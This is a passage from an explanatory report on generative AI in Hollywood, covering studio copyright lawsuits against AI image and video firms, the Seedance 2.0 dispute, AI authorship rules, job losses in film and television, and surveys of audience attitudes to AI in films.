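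Studios may find harm easier to prove, because a customer who wants a picture of Shrek can get one from Midjourney instead of buying one from a company that licenses the character from Universal. Copyright owners also argue that they lose licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents owners, says in a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York that AI companies already buy training licences in "robust" markets. Both Californian judges rejected that kind of argument as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles it to charge one. But the brief cites a 1994 decision in which a New York appeals court counted lost licence fees against Texaco, which had photocopied scientific articles.

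The studios should soon know much more about what Midjourney copied. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the material includes captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. Captions that name Darth Vader would help the studios show that the model learnt to connect the name with the character.

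### Pictures of other people's characters

The studios put more weight on what AI models output than on how they are trained, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). That makes sense, because a judge who accepts that training is fair use may still find that a recognisable image of Darth Vader infringes copyright. But the studios may have to argue about each picture separately, since one user's Darth Vader may be a close copy and another's a parody.

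Copyright protects distinctive characters as well as whole films, and AI image generators may produce those characters even when users don't ask for them by name. According to eWeek, the studios allege in their complaint against Midjourney that the prompt "superhero fight scene" produced two recognisable versions of Spider-Man. How often this happens matters, but Midjourney can't easily find out how many prompts the studios' lawyers tried before getting the pictures in their complaint. In June the magistrate judge let the studios keep the unused prompts private as part of their lawyers' preparation. In *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) thinks this makes it harder to examine how readily the model infringes.

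Midjourney also argues that its users make the images. It says the vast majority of more than a billion images have nothing to do with the studios' characters, many of the others are commentary or harmless fan art, and the studios never used its procedure for taking down specific pictures. That procedure comes from a law that protects websites when users post infringing material. The lawyer Robert Rosenberg told Bloomberg why the law might not apply to Midjourney: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." His argument is persuasive because the user may type only a few words and the software supplies the rest.

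If the court decides that users did the copying, the studios can still argue that Midjourney is liable for helping users copy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that Sony was not liable for copying done with its video recorder, which had plenty of lawful uses, but it ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005 because Grokster had promoted piracy. In March 2026 it narrowed this kind of liability by ruling for Cox, an internet provider that music companies had sued for continuing to serve customers who pirated songs.

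OpenAI has used the Cox ruling successfully, and in July Midjourney asked for the same result, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios replied that the ruling doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not decided by mid-October. A win for Midjourney would end the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, but not the claims that Midjourney itself copied the studios' work.

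The studios have a simpler case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' characters in its adverts. It also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. On 22 May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that MiniMax gave the court grounds for jurisdiction when it applied for an American trademark. The judge found the claims about training, output and advertising plausible, but the studios still have to prove them. They may also struggle to collect damages from a company based in Shanghai.

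Neither lawsuit has produced a public settlement. The judge in the Midjourney case set a deadline of 19 August 2026 for private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025), but the case was still going in the autumn.

### Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt and Seedance 2.0

On 11 February 2026 the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted about a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop. According to ProPakistani, he said it came from a two-line prompt in Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's new video model. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool*, predicted that one person at a computer would soon make a film "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases", according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out* (2026).

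The video that made Seedance famous is an awkward example of copyright infringement. Copyright doesn't protect an actor's face, so Cruise and Pitt would have to rely on their likeness rights, and a rooftop fight doesn't necessarily copy any particular film. Other Seedance clips gave the studios a stronger case because they showed characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants.

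Disney sent ByteDance a letter on 13 February demanding that it stop. David Singer, who also leads the case against Midjourney, accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Disney also alleged that Seedance came with a pirated library of Disney characters. Paramount sent a letter too, and Netflix threatened to sue immediately, according to Piracy Monitor's list of news coverage. A week after Disney's letter, the Motion Picture Association sent its own, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

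ByteDance said it respected intellectual property. By 16 February it was promising safeguards to stop Seedance from generating famous characters and celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). It did not explain what it would change, as the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) points out, and the Motion Picture Association wanted measures it could verify.

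Some safeguards against copying are weak. The simplest kind rejects prompts that name a protected character, but it would let through "superhero fight scene", which could still produce one. A better kind also checks the finished frames against pictures of known characters before showing the user the result. This catches more copies but may also block a lawful parody or a child in a Spider-Man costume.

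The studios got a promise from ByteDance within days, while their lawsuit against Midjourney had gone more than a year without a ruling on the main questions. The chatbot company Character.AI had also changed how it used Disney's characters after a similar letter from Disney in September 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a letter works only if the company fears a lawsuit or wants to do business with the sender. ByteDance may well have wanted the business, since a studios' group had signed an AI deal with it by August.

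### Disney's licence to OpenAI

Disney had already tried licensing its characters for AI videos. In December 2025 it agreed to let people use Mickey Mouse and more than 200 other characters in videos made with OpenAI's Sora. The licence was to last three years and excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1bn in OpenAI.

A licence lets the owner decide which characters the public can use, and how. It also gives the developer a selling point that its competitors can't lawfully copy. But Disney's agreement with OpenAI and its planned investment both collapsed when OpenAI shut down Sora in March 2026.

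The collapse of Disney's deal with OpenAI is weak evidence against licensing in general. OpenAI wanted its scarce chips for other work, and Disney kept its characters and could license them to someone else. The deal may help Disney in court, because it shows that an AI company was willing to negotiate for characters that Midjourney offers without permission. It is less useful against Midjourney's claim that no market exists for training data, because its main purpose was to let Sora's users generate the characters. Google's reported talks with studios about paying for training rights would be better evidence of such a market.

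### Who owns a generated shot?

A studio may not own the copyright in a picture it lawfully generates with AI. The US Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that copyright protects only what a human has created. Using AI as a tool does not remove protection from the human part, the Office said, but material that software generates entirely has no protection. Judges don't have to follow the Office, but a company normally has to register an American work with it before suing over infringement. Applicants must identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and leave it out of their claim.

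The US Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, writing prompts does not normally make someone the author of the result. A prompt expresses an idea, but the software determines most of what the picture looks like, and the same prompt can produce many different pictures. Trying again and picking the best result doesn't give the user more control over how the software draws it. By that reasoning, Eline van der Velden's team would not own the American copyright in Tilly Norwood's face just because the team went through about 2,000 versions.

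Suppose a studio films an actor on a pier, and an artist uses AI to remove a modern crane and extend the harbour wall. People wrote, performed, framed and edited the scene, so the studio can still sue anyone who copies it. A rival could perhaps reuse the generated stretch of wall in another film, but it would gain almost nothing.

Suppose the keeper's companion is a talking seal that a producer made entirely from prompts. The studio can still stop people from selling copies of the film, because the script, the acting and the editing are human work. But a rival might be free to put an identical seal on lunchboxes or in its own film. The studio might own the seal's dialogue and a human actor's recorded voice, and trademark law might protect the seal's name. But the studio would have a weak claim to the seal's appearance, which is what sells toys and sequels.

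The studio could reduce this risk by having an artist draw the seal before using the software. If viewers can still recognise the artist's drawing in the generated shots, the Office accepts that the artist's contribution stays protected. People can also gain copyright by changing generated pictures creatively or arranging them in an original way. The studio should keep the drawings and a record of who changed what.

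The courts have so far agreed with the Copyright Office that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his machine as the sole author of a picture, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him on that ground. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The appeals court's ruling doesn't settle how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had stated in his copyright application that the machine made the picture alone.

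In 2024, the artist Jason Allen filed a lawsuit that raised the question of whether extensive prompting can make someone the author of an AI-generated image. He says he used at least 624 Midjourney prompts to make an image that won a prize at Colorado's state fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the generated parts. If a court accepted that so much prompting makes someone an author, studios would have less reason to avoid generated characters. The existing rule already leaves them free to use AI for planning, cleaning up sound and most effects shots, since the film's value lies mainly in what people made.

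### Suing AI companies while using AI

Midjourney accuses the studios of wanting to "have it both ways". It says studio employees and effects suppliers have used its service for the studios' benefit, and that its images were the basis for set designs in an Oscar-winning film. It also suspects that the studios have developed or used other models trained on public images without permission. Midjourney argues that if they have, this shows the industry regards such training as fair.

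Midjourney asked the court to order the studios to hand over documents about their own use of AI. Grant reported that the magistrate judge denied the request in June, but the judge allowed part of it. The studios must disclose their plans for AI that makes images or video for consumers featuring the characters in the lawsuit, and the uses of it they have approved. They don't have to disclose AI work that isn't meant for consumers. The judge noted that courts usually reject the defence that everybody else is doing it.

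The studios could keep much of their AI use hidden under that ruling, including storyboards and internal experiments. Midjourney wants those disclosed too, because a studio that trained a storyboard tool on unlicensed pictures would have copied them just as a public image generator does. It asked the district judge, John Kronstadt, to overrule the limits. He questioned the limits at a hearing on 17 August, suggesting that the studios' use of copyrighted works might affect the market for licences, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

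Singer calls the request a "fishing expedition". In a filing quoted in Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*, he wrote that the studios "do not seek to stop AI technology" or shut Midjourney down, but only to stop it from copying their films and characters.

Disney can reasonably object to what some people make with AI while using AI itself. It can plan a set with an image generator and still object when someone sells pictures of Darth Vader, just as it can use cameras and object when someone films its movies in a cinema. Its position on training is harder to defend. If Disney's artists use a model whose developer copied other people's pictures without asking, Disney benefits from the practice it calls infringement. Midjourney has accused Disney of this but has not yet proved it in public.

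A studio could avoid the inconsistency by using only models trained on its own films or on licensed material. That is easier for Disney, which has a huge library and can afford custom software, than for a small producer who rents whatever model is cheapest. If the courts decide that training requires permission, the small producer may have to pay more for AI tools, while Disney could earn money by licensing its films to AI companies.

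## What has AI done to film and television jobs?

Union contracts and copyright law restrict what studios can do with AI, but they don't guarantee anyone work. American film and sound-recording companies employ nearly a quarter fewer people than in spring 2023. Most of that fall probably has other causes, and how much of the rest AI caused can't be determined from public figures.

### A forecast for 2026

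The most cited forecast comes from *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report by the consulting firm CVL Economics. It estimated that generative AI would disrupt about 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or 21.4% of the total.

CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in late 2023. Its film estimate draws on 150 of them, including 30 from broadcasting. CVL asked whether AI would merge or replace job titles in their part of the business within three years, what share of jobs this would affect, and which occupations were most at risk. It then combined the answers with official employment figures and data from job adverts. The estimate mostly reflects what executives and managers expected a year after ChatGPT came out.

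CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI would affect enough of its tasks for an employer to merge it with another job, replace it with a different one or eliminate it, so a disrupted job is not necessarily lost. If a studio merges two storyboard jobs into one, both are disrupted, but only one person is out of work. CVL gave this warning itself, but The Next Web left it out when it reported that AI could "erase or absorb" 118,500 jobs. The estimate is also too low because it excludes freelancers, though it overstates the net effect by excluding any new jobs that AI creates.

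The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation commissioned the study. All four speak for people whose work AI threatens, so they had reason to welcome a high estimate. But some of the answers didn't help their case. Only 15% of the film respondents expected AI to displace animators, storyboard artists or illustrators, while about a third expected it to displace sound editors and 3D modellers.

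The survey is harder to trust because three-quarters of all respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their division, although only a quarter of the companies had an AI programme in place. Some respondents may have been thinking of staff who used ChatGPT on their own, or may have misread the question.

### What happened instead

At first glance, the forecast seems to have come true. The table uses monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* and TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026).

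| Month | US film and sound-recording jobs | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 426,900 | |
| August 2023 | 390,000 | −36,900 |
| March 2025 | 350,700 | −39,300 |
| March 2026 | 337,400 | −13,300 |
| October 2026 (preliminary) | 328,400 | −9,000 |

The total fall of 98,500 jobs, or 23%, is not comparable with CVL's 21.4%, though the percentages are close. More than a third of the fall came in three months of 2023, when strikes halted production and before CVL started its survey. CVL also defined the industry more broadly, starting from 555,000 jobs. Its forecast covered jobs that AI would change, including some that would survive, while the official figures include losses from every cause.

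The official category includes cinema staff, but cinema jobs don't account for the fall. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), employment in cinemas has been fairly stable since July 2022, while employment in film and video production has declined.

FRED's *Employment for Information* index, which covers film and video and includes the self-employed, fell from 100 in 2022 to 85.3 in 2024, then only to 84.1 in 2025. Most of the decline therefore came before AI video was good enough for much professional work, although image generators could already have taken work from concept artists. Monthly payroll figures kept falling in 2026, so the timing doesn't rule out a growing effect from AI.

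Los Angeles has done worse than the country as a whole. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports on a county study that found an average of 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from the 2022 peak.

Filming has declined too. FilmLA, the non-profit organisation that coordinates permits, counted 19,694 on-location shoot days in 2025, 16.1% fewer than in 2024 (*Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*). In 2026 it counted 5,121 in the first quarter (*Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*, 2026), 4,711 in the second (*California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production*, 2026) and 4,171 in the third (*On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%*, 2026). The total for those nine months is about 7% lower than for the same period in 2025.

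### Separating AI from everything else

Several things happened to Hollywood at once, but each should leave a different pattern in the figures.

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | Fewer productions everywhere, with most occupations losing work together |
| Strikes | A sharp drop in 2023, then a recovery |
| Productions moving away | Losses in Los Angeles and gains elsewhere |
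| Mergers | Cuts mainly where the two companies have duplicate departments |
| AI | Fewer hours per production in exposed occupations, wherever people do the work |

The streaming boom explains a lot of the job losses. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to Hall. Based on the county's percentages, Los Angeles had about 117,000 film and television jobs in 2019 and 145,000 in 2022. So about half of the 53,000 jobs it lost by 2025 had been added between 2019 and 2022.

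The strikes explain the sudden drop in employment but not why it stayed low. California's film and sound-recording jobs fell from 172,300 in 2022 to 131,900 in 2023, according to FRED's *All Employees*. The number barely changed in 2024, after the strikes had ended, then fell to 123,300 in 2025. New York City's employment recovered somewhat in 2024 but was still about 20% below its 2022 level in 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees* series for the city.

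Los Angeles has also lost work to other places. Its share of American streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. With its old share, it would have made about 143 of the 2025 series instead of about 98. The Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity's *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) attributes more than three-quarters of the decline in film production to lost market share. It says the county began losing market share decades ago, long before generative AI. CVL, the firm behind the best-known AI forecast, helped write the study, so it has since found a different main cause for this part of the decline.

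Productions move easily in response to tax credits. In the third quarter of 2026, subsidised film and television projects accounted for 505 shoot days in Los Angeles, up from 242 a year earlier. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved there from British Columbia, and its showrunner gave the tax credit as the reason. But relocation doesn't fully explain the decline in Los Angeles filming, because Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending has also been falling internationally.

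The types of filming that declined are mixed evidence of AI's effect. *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (Fuster, 2026) attributes the second-quarter fall to reality television leaving the city. AI is unlikely to have caused that, since a programme about real people has to film them. AI is a more plausible cause of the 15.9% fall in commercials in the third quarter, because a short advert is much easier to generate than a series. But commercials don't qualify for California's tax credit, so producers may have filmed them somewhere cheaper.

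Mergers will probably affect jobs more in the next few years than they have in the past few. *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) reports a county estimate that about 4,500 jobs in Los Angeles County are at risk over three years, while Hall gives 2,495 for Greater Los Angeles. Neither figure counts cuts that have already happened.

AI could be affecting jobs in ways that none of these figures show. A studio might make the same number of films with smaller crews and keep the same market share. FilmLA doesn't count filming on soundstages, so if a director replaces ten days on location with a stage and generated backgrounds, FilmLA's count falls by ten shoot days even though the film still employs people in the city.

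The best evidence would be hours worked, by occupation, on similar productions with and without AI. Suppose compositors, who combine the separate parts of an effects shot, used to spend 20 hours on a certain kind of shot, and now spend 12 on productions that have adopted AI and 18 on similar productions that haven't. AI would then probably account for six of the eight hours saved. Researchers would also need to know how many shots each production ordered and where people did the work, because a studio might have used the savings to order more shots or sent some of them abroad. Netflix could make a good start by comparing its roughly 300 titles that used AI with the rest.

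### Which workers are most exposed?

Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effects on film and television jobs because so many people work from one project to the next. CVL puts self-employment and similar arrangements at about 29% of work in arts, design, entertainment and media, compared with 7% across all occupations. When a producer uses AI instead of hiring a freelance illustrator, nobody announces a job cut, but the illustrator gets fewer calls and may not know why.

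**Visual effects artists** face AI tools that can do several parts of their work. CVL found that among film companies that had adopted AI or were planning to, 44% were using it to help with 3D models and 37% with compositing. But the biggest recent collapse in the visual effects business had other causes. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, failed in February 2025, and its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly corporate split and the writers' strike.

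**Concept and storyboard artists** are easier to replace because planning pictures don't have to be good enough for the screen. A director who once asked an artist for six versions of a castle can now generate 50 and pay the artist to improve one. The artist still works on the film, but for fewer days. Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* caused an early controversy in 2023 with an opening sequence that relied heavily on AI. Method Studios, which made it, said that artists and animators had contributed and that no artists had lost their jobs to AI. That may be true of its existing staff, but Method might otherwise have hired more people.

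**Dubbing actors** could lose work to cloned voices. CVL also expected demand for multilingual voice actors to fall because of software that matches lip movements to a new language. Amazon used such software on *Maxton Hall* but still hired voice actors.

**Background actors** risk losing work whenever a production generates a crowd with AI instead of hiring one. The number of days extras work on each production would measure this loss fairly directly, if studios published it.

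Junior editors do much of the labelling and sorting that AI now speeds up. CVL thought entry-level jobs were the most likely to disappear, and warned that this could leave too few experienced workers in 10 to 20 years. An assistant who prepares footage also sees how an editor thinks. A studio that saves that assistant's wages may not notice the lost training until it needs another editor.

Editors in California are short of work. The Motion Picture Editors Guild's *Keep Post Alive!* (2026) reports that the union has lost nearly 17% of its active members in the state since 2022, and that 23% fewer post-production workers have industry health insurance than four years ago. The guild mainly blames tax credits elsewhere, though it has a reason to emphasise that cause because it is campaigning for a Californian credit. The guild also reports that over six years its eastern membership has grown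 while its Californian membership has shrunk. New York has a tax credit for post-production, and editors on both coasts can use the same AI tools. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though it could still have reduced work in both places.

The union chose Austin Scott, a former board member, to illustrate the campaign. Scott is a picture editor who couldn't find work and now makes a living from illustration, CineMontage (2026) reports. The magazine doesn't blame AI for his unemployment, but he has moved into another occupation that AI can do cheaply. *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’* (Bushman, 2026) quotes other film workers in Los Angeles who describe "a dying industry" and an "incredibly uncertain" one. These accounts are good evidence that work is hard to find, but weaker evidence of the cause, since workers rarely learn why a producer didn't hire them.

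AI has also created some jobs. Doug Liman's producers planned to use 55 AI artists on *Bitcoin*, and studios are advertising for people with AI skills. In CVL's survey, 94% of respondents expected new roles or job titles. But a new title may only mean that a compositor now also writes prompts. And the drivers and set builders a production no longer needs can't easily become AI artists.

### Will AI replace nine in ten animators?

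Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, made the most dramatic prediction. He told a Bloomberg conference in November 2023 that a top animated film had once taken 500 artists five years, and that within three years it wouldn't take a tenth of that. The Next Web's version is slightly different, saying that AI could eliminate 90% of animation artists' jobs.

This was a claim about the work needed for each film, so it would mean 90% fewer jobs only if studios made the same number of films. To keep every artist employed, studios would have to make ten times as many, which audiences are unlikely to want.

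Netflix, by contrast, presents its AI tools as a help to creators. The tools can help artists even while jobs disappear. If AI lets an artist finish ten shots a week instead of five, a studio that orders the same number of shots needs only half as many artists. Studios will probably order some additional shots, because productions use AI for shots they couldn't otherwise afford, but they would have to order twice as many to save every job in this example.

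Katzenberg's three-year timetable, which ended in November 2026, was probably too short. Google's short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* still needed artists to animate every frame, although one short film is weak evidence. Major animated features take years to make, so many of those now in cinemas went into production before the latest tools existed.

National employment figures can't settle what AI has done to film and television jobs. The Animation Guild represented just over 5,000 people when CVL published its study. If all of them lost their jobs, the official total for film and sound recording would fall by only about 1.5%. If studios list every artist, the credits of animated features released over the next few years would be a better test, because anyone can count the names.

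## Do audiences object to AI in films?

Studios would have a strong reason to limit AI if viewers refused to watch films made with it. In surveys, most Americans object to AI actors and AI-written scripts, but more accept AI effects and dubbing than reject them. It is much harder to tell whether these opinions change what people watch, because viewers often don't know which films used AI.

### Which uses people accept

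The most detailed public survey is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025). From 2 to 5 October 2025, the polling company asked 1,106 American adults whether it was "acceptable or unacceptable" for film-makers to use AI in each of 15 ways. YouGov drew the respondents from its volunteer panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. The margin of error is four points. The table gives 11 of the 15 uses. Respondents who chose neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" weren't sure.

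| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% |
| Generating dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | 45% | 33% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| Making trailers | 36% | 39% |
| Generating all the visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
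| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Recreating dead actors | 18% | 59% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% |

More people accept than reject the use of AI to alter dialogue, which resembles its use on the Hungarian in *The Brutalist*. The critics who objected to that film during Oscar season may not have been typical of the public. *As Deep as the Grave* faces a harder audience, since only 18% think it acceptable to recreate a dead actor.

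YouGov ran the survey days after Eline van der Velden said agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, so some respondents probably had Norwood in mind. But the research firm NRG later got similar results. In its study with TheWrap, 56% of respondents said AI actors would never be as good as humans, and 7% said they already were. Almost three in five said it would be unacceptable for a studio to release a film AI had written from scratch, close to YouGov's 57%.

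In the YouGov survey, a third of respondents accept a film in which AI generates all the visuals and sound from a human script, but only 11% accept replacing all the actors, even though the first film would have no human actors either. Some respondents may have imagined a cartoon. Others may have thought of the writer when the question mentioned a script, and of someone losing a job when it mentioned actors. A studio could get a warmer response to the same film by describing it differently.

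Luminate, an entertainment data company, got less favorable answers than YouGov by asking how comfortable people were. In Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), the share who are comfortable exceeds the share who are uncomfortable by 10 points for visual effects and 2 points for dubbing. The equivalent gaps in YouGov's figures are 40 and 25 points.

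The two companies' results don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can think film-makers are entitled to use AI and still not like it. Luminate also offered a neutral answer, which about a third of people chose, so its +10 means that roughly 38% were comfortable with AI effects and 28% were not. Both surveys ranked effects above dubbing and put replacement actors near the bottom, and that order is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

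Broad questions are even less informative. Duke University's technology policy site cites a British YouGov poll in which 48% found AI in film-making acceptable and 39% didn't, and a study by the radio company iHeartMedia in which 75% of people didn't want AI in their media. Somebody who wants AI to translate subtitles but not to write scripts has no good way to answer either question. The data journalist Daniel Parris similarly writes that support for AI art in general changes once pollsters ask about particular uses (*How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?*).

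Luminate found that interest in AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025, even as more people were using AI themselves. In Hub Entertainment Research's *AI & Audiences* (2025), 73% had tried a generative tool, up from 57% a year earlier. Familiarity may still make people more accepting of AI. Hub notes that people who know more about it are more accepting, but that could be because people who already like AI are more likely to learn about it.

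### Are young people different?

Young adults are the age group most likely to go to the cinema. In a poll of 5,000 people in August 2026, 20% of those aged 18 to 29 had been to a cinema in the past week, compared with 15% of those aged 30 to 44 and under 10% of older groups, according to The Ankler's *Gen Z Goes to the Movies Most*.

In a YouGov survey, 53% of respondents said an AI-generated character in a live-action film would reduce their interest in watching it, while 6% said it would increase their interest. Under-30s were not unusually hostile to AI characters, as 59% said one would reduce their interest, compared with 53% of over-65s.

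The gap is much wider on effects, which 49% of under-30s and 74% of over-65s find acceptable. YouGov had fewer than 300 people in each group, so small differences mean little, but a 25-point gap is too large to put down to chance. Under-30s are more accepting than over-65s of making an actor look younger (46% compared with 31%).

Teenagers may be more open to AI than young adults. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) reports that 13- to 17-year-olds are more interested than put off by every kind of AI-assisted entertainment. Net interest in films and series with AI scripts was 58 points lower among 18- to 24-year-olds. People don't usually change that much between school and college, and Luminate's summary doesn't give the number of teenagers surveyed, so a studio shouldn't plan around the result until another survey finds the same.

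Another survey of young people, by researchers affiliated with UCLA, found less enthusiasm for AI. The researchers asked about 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 24 which media can tell a story. Films were chosen by 70.2% and AI by 41.3%, which put AI sixth out of eight, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Young audiences favor new actors over influencers in UCLA survey*. Just over half said stories about AI fascinated or excited them, so enjoying those stories evidently doesn't make people want AI to tell them.

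NRG's latest figures, from November 2026, cover Generation Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012. Nearly two-thirds think creating main characters with AI is unacceptable. But 39% have some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than in the two generations before them, according to Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*.

### Do people want labels?

Almost everyone says they want to know when a film used AI. In November 2025, Hub surveyed 2,500 Americans aged 16 to 74 who had broadband. Advanced Television reports that 72% thought companies should always disclose any use of AI, 21% wanted disclosure only if AI played a major role, and 7% saw no need. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) combines the first two groups to get 93%, while Hub's own summary gives the figure as "almost 90%".

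Current disclosure rules require far less than a label for any use of AI. But people nearly always say yes when a pollster offers them more information with no drawback, and such a label would end up on a great many films. Viewers couldn't tell from it whether AI had timed the subtitles or generated the lead performance. A label for major uses only, which 21% of respondents want, would be more useful.

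A label would also address only some of people's worries. In Hub's survey, 59% worried about not knowing what is real, which a label could help with. But 61% worried about companies using someone's likeness without permission, and 57% about lost jobs.

### What people watch

Some films known for using AI have been hits, and others have flopped. *Alien: Romulus*, which recreated Ian Holm, cost about $80m and took about $350m worldwide. *Here*, which made Tom Hanks look younger, cost around $50m and took about $16m. *The Brutalist* cost just under $10m and took about $50m, most of it after the row over its AI-altered Hungarian dialogue had begun, but nobody knows what it would have taken without the row. The *Alien* series already had plenty of fans, and *Here* had poor reviews for reasons that had little to do with AI.

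*Young Washington* is a slightly better test, because people could find out about its AI shots before buying a ticket. The director, Jon Erwin, was defending the shots as safe and affordable when the film came out in July 2026 (D'Silva, 2026, *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*). Even so, ticket sales don't distinguish people who didn't mind the AI from those who never heard about it.

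For most titles made with AI, hardly anyone hears that it was used. Suppose 10m people would normally watch a series, 5% of them learn that it used AI, and half of those refuse to watch. The series loses 250,000 viewers, or 2.5%, which is too small a loss to notice because viewership varies between series for many other reasons. If all 10m had known and half had refused, it would have lost 5m. So if Netflix's roughly 300 titles with generative AI are as popular as its others, that is weak evidence that viewers accept the technology, because Netflix has named few of those titles.

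Some viewers notice AI in films and dislike it. Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old graduate from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August when an animated segment struck him as AI-generated. He found it "really off-putting", according to Cheng (2026) in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Roth admitted using generative AI in some scenes and was heavily criticized on social media. But Rampe was already watching the film, so his objection could only reduce ticket sales if he told other people or skipped Roth's next film.

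Viewers mostly notice AI when it looks bad, so they may conclude that all of it does. In YouGov's survey, 41% of respondents, and 61% of under-30s, thought they could tell if a live-action film contained an AI character. They could be too confident. In a test that Luminate cites, people heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97% failed to tell them apart. Guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so many listeners must have been misled rather than unsure, unless the researchers counted "don't know" as a failure. Viewers have more to check in a face than in a song, but less in a background.

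### The same work with a different label

A fair experiment would show the same scene to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that AI had made it. Any consistent difference in how much they liked it would come from being told about the AI.

The closest published evidence concerns music. Researchers at Stanford University and Reed College found that people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI than with music labelled as human, even when a human had composed the music labelled as AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. If film viewers react the same way, better software won't remove their whole objection, because part of it is to the idea of AI. Studios would also have a commercial reason not to disclose that they use AI.

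The result may not fully apply to films. An AI label on a song suggests that AI composed the music itself, but a label on a film might refer only to background scenery, such as a river behind the actors. The effect on films could be small for scenery and large for a lead performance, which would fit the surveys.

Amazon could already learn something about whether viewers object to AI. It offers *Maxton Hall* with and without AI-altered lips, so it can see which version people choose and whether they finish the episode. People who choose the altered version may already like dubbing more, so Amazon could compare the versions more reliably by offering them at random.

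### Films made mostly with AI

Viewers can't overlook AI when it makes nearly everything on screen. Online comments on Darren Aronofsky's *On This Day... 1776* included "garbage", "slop" and "a waste of time", according to the personal newsletter massiveflux. One commenter asked why such a good director had thrown it all away. The newsletter picked only a few comments, and angry people comment more than mildly satisfied ones, so these don't show what the whole audience thought.

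Some people also judge a film before they can watch it. The newsletter quotes a Reddit user who said, months before Doug Liman was due to finish his Bitcoin film, that it didn't look good.

Ash and Pooya Koosha, two brothers born in Iran, had a better argument for using AI in *Dreams of Violets*. Their 75-minute drama fictionalises the mass killing of civilians during Iran's protests in January 2026, when the country was under a near-total communications blackout and nobody could have filmed there in the normal way. The brothers worked without cameras, sets or actors, using AI video models along with news reports, photographs and eyewitness accounts. The film premiered in June at the Tribeca festival in New York, and was the first fully AI-generated feature in a major festival's official programme, according to Boykey Sidley (2026), in *AI is disrupting the hallowed ground of filmmaking*.

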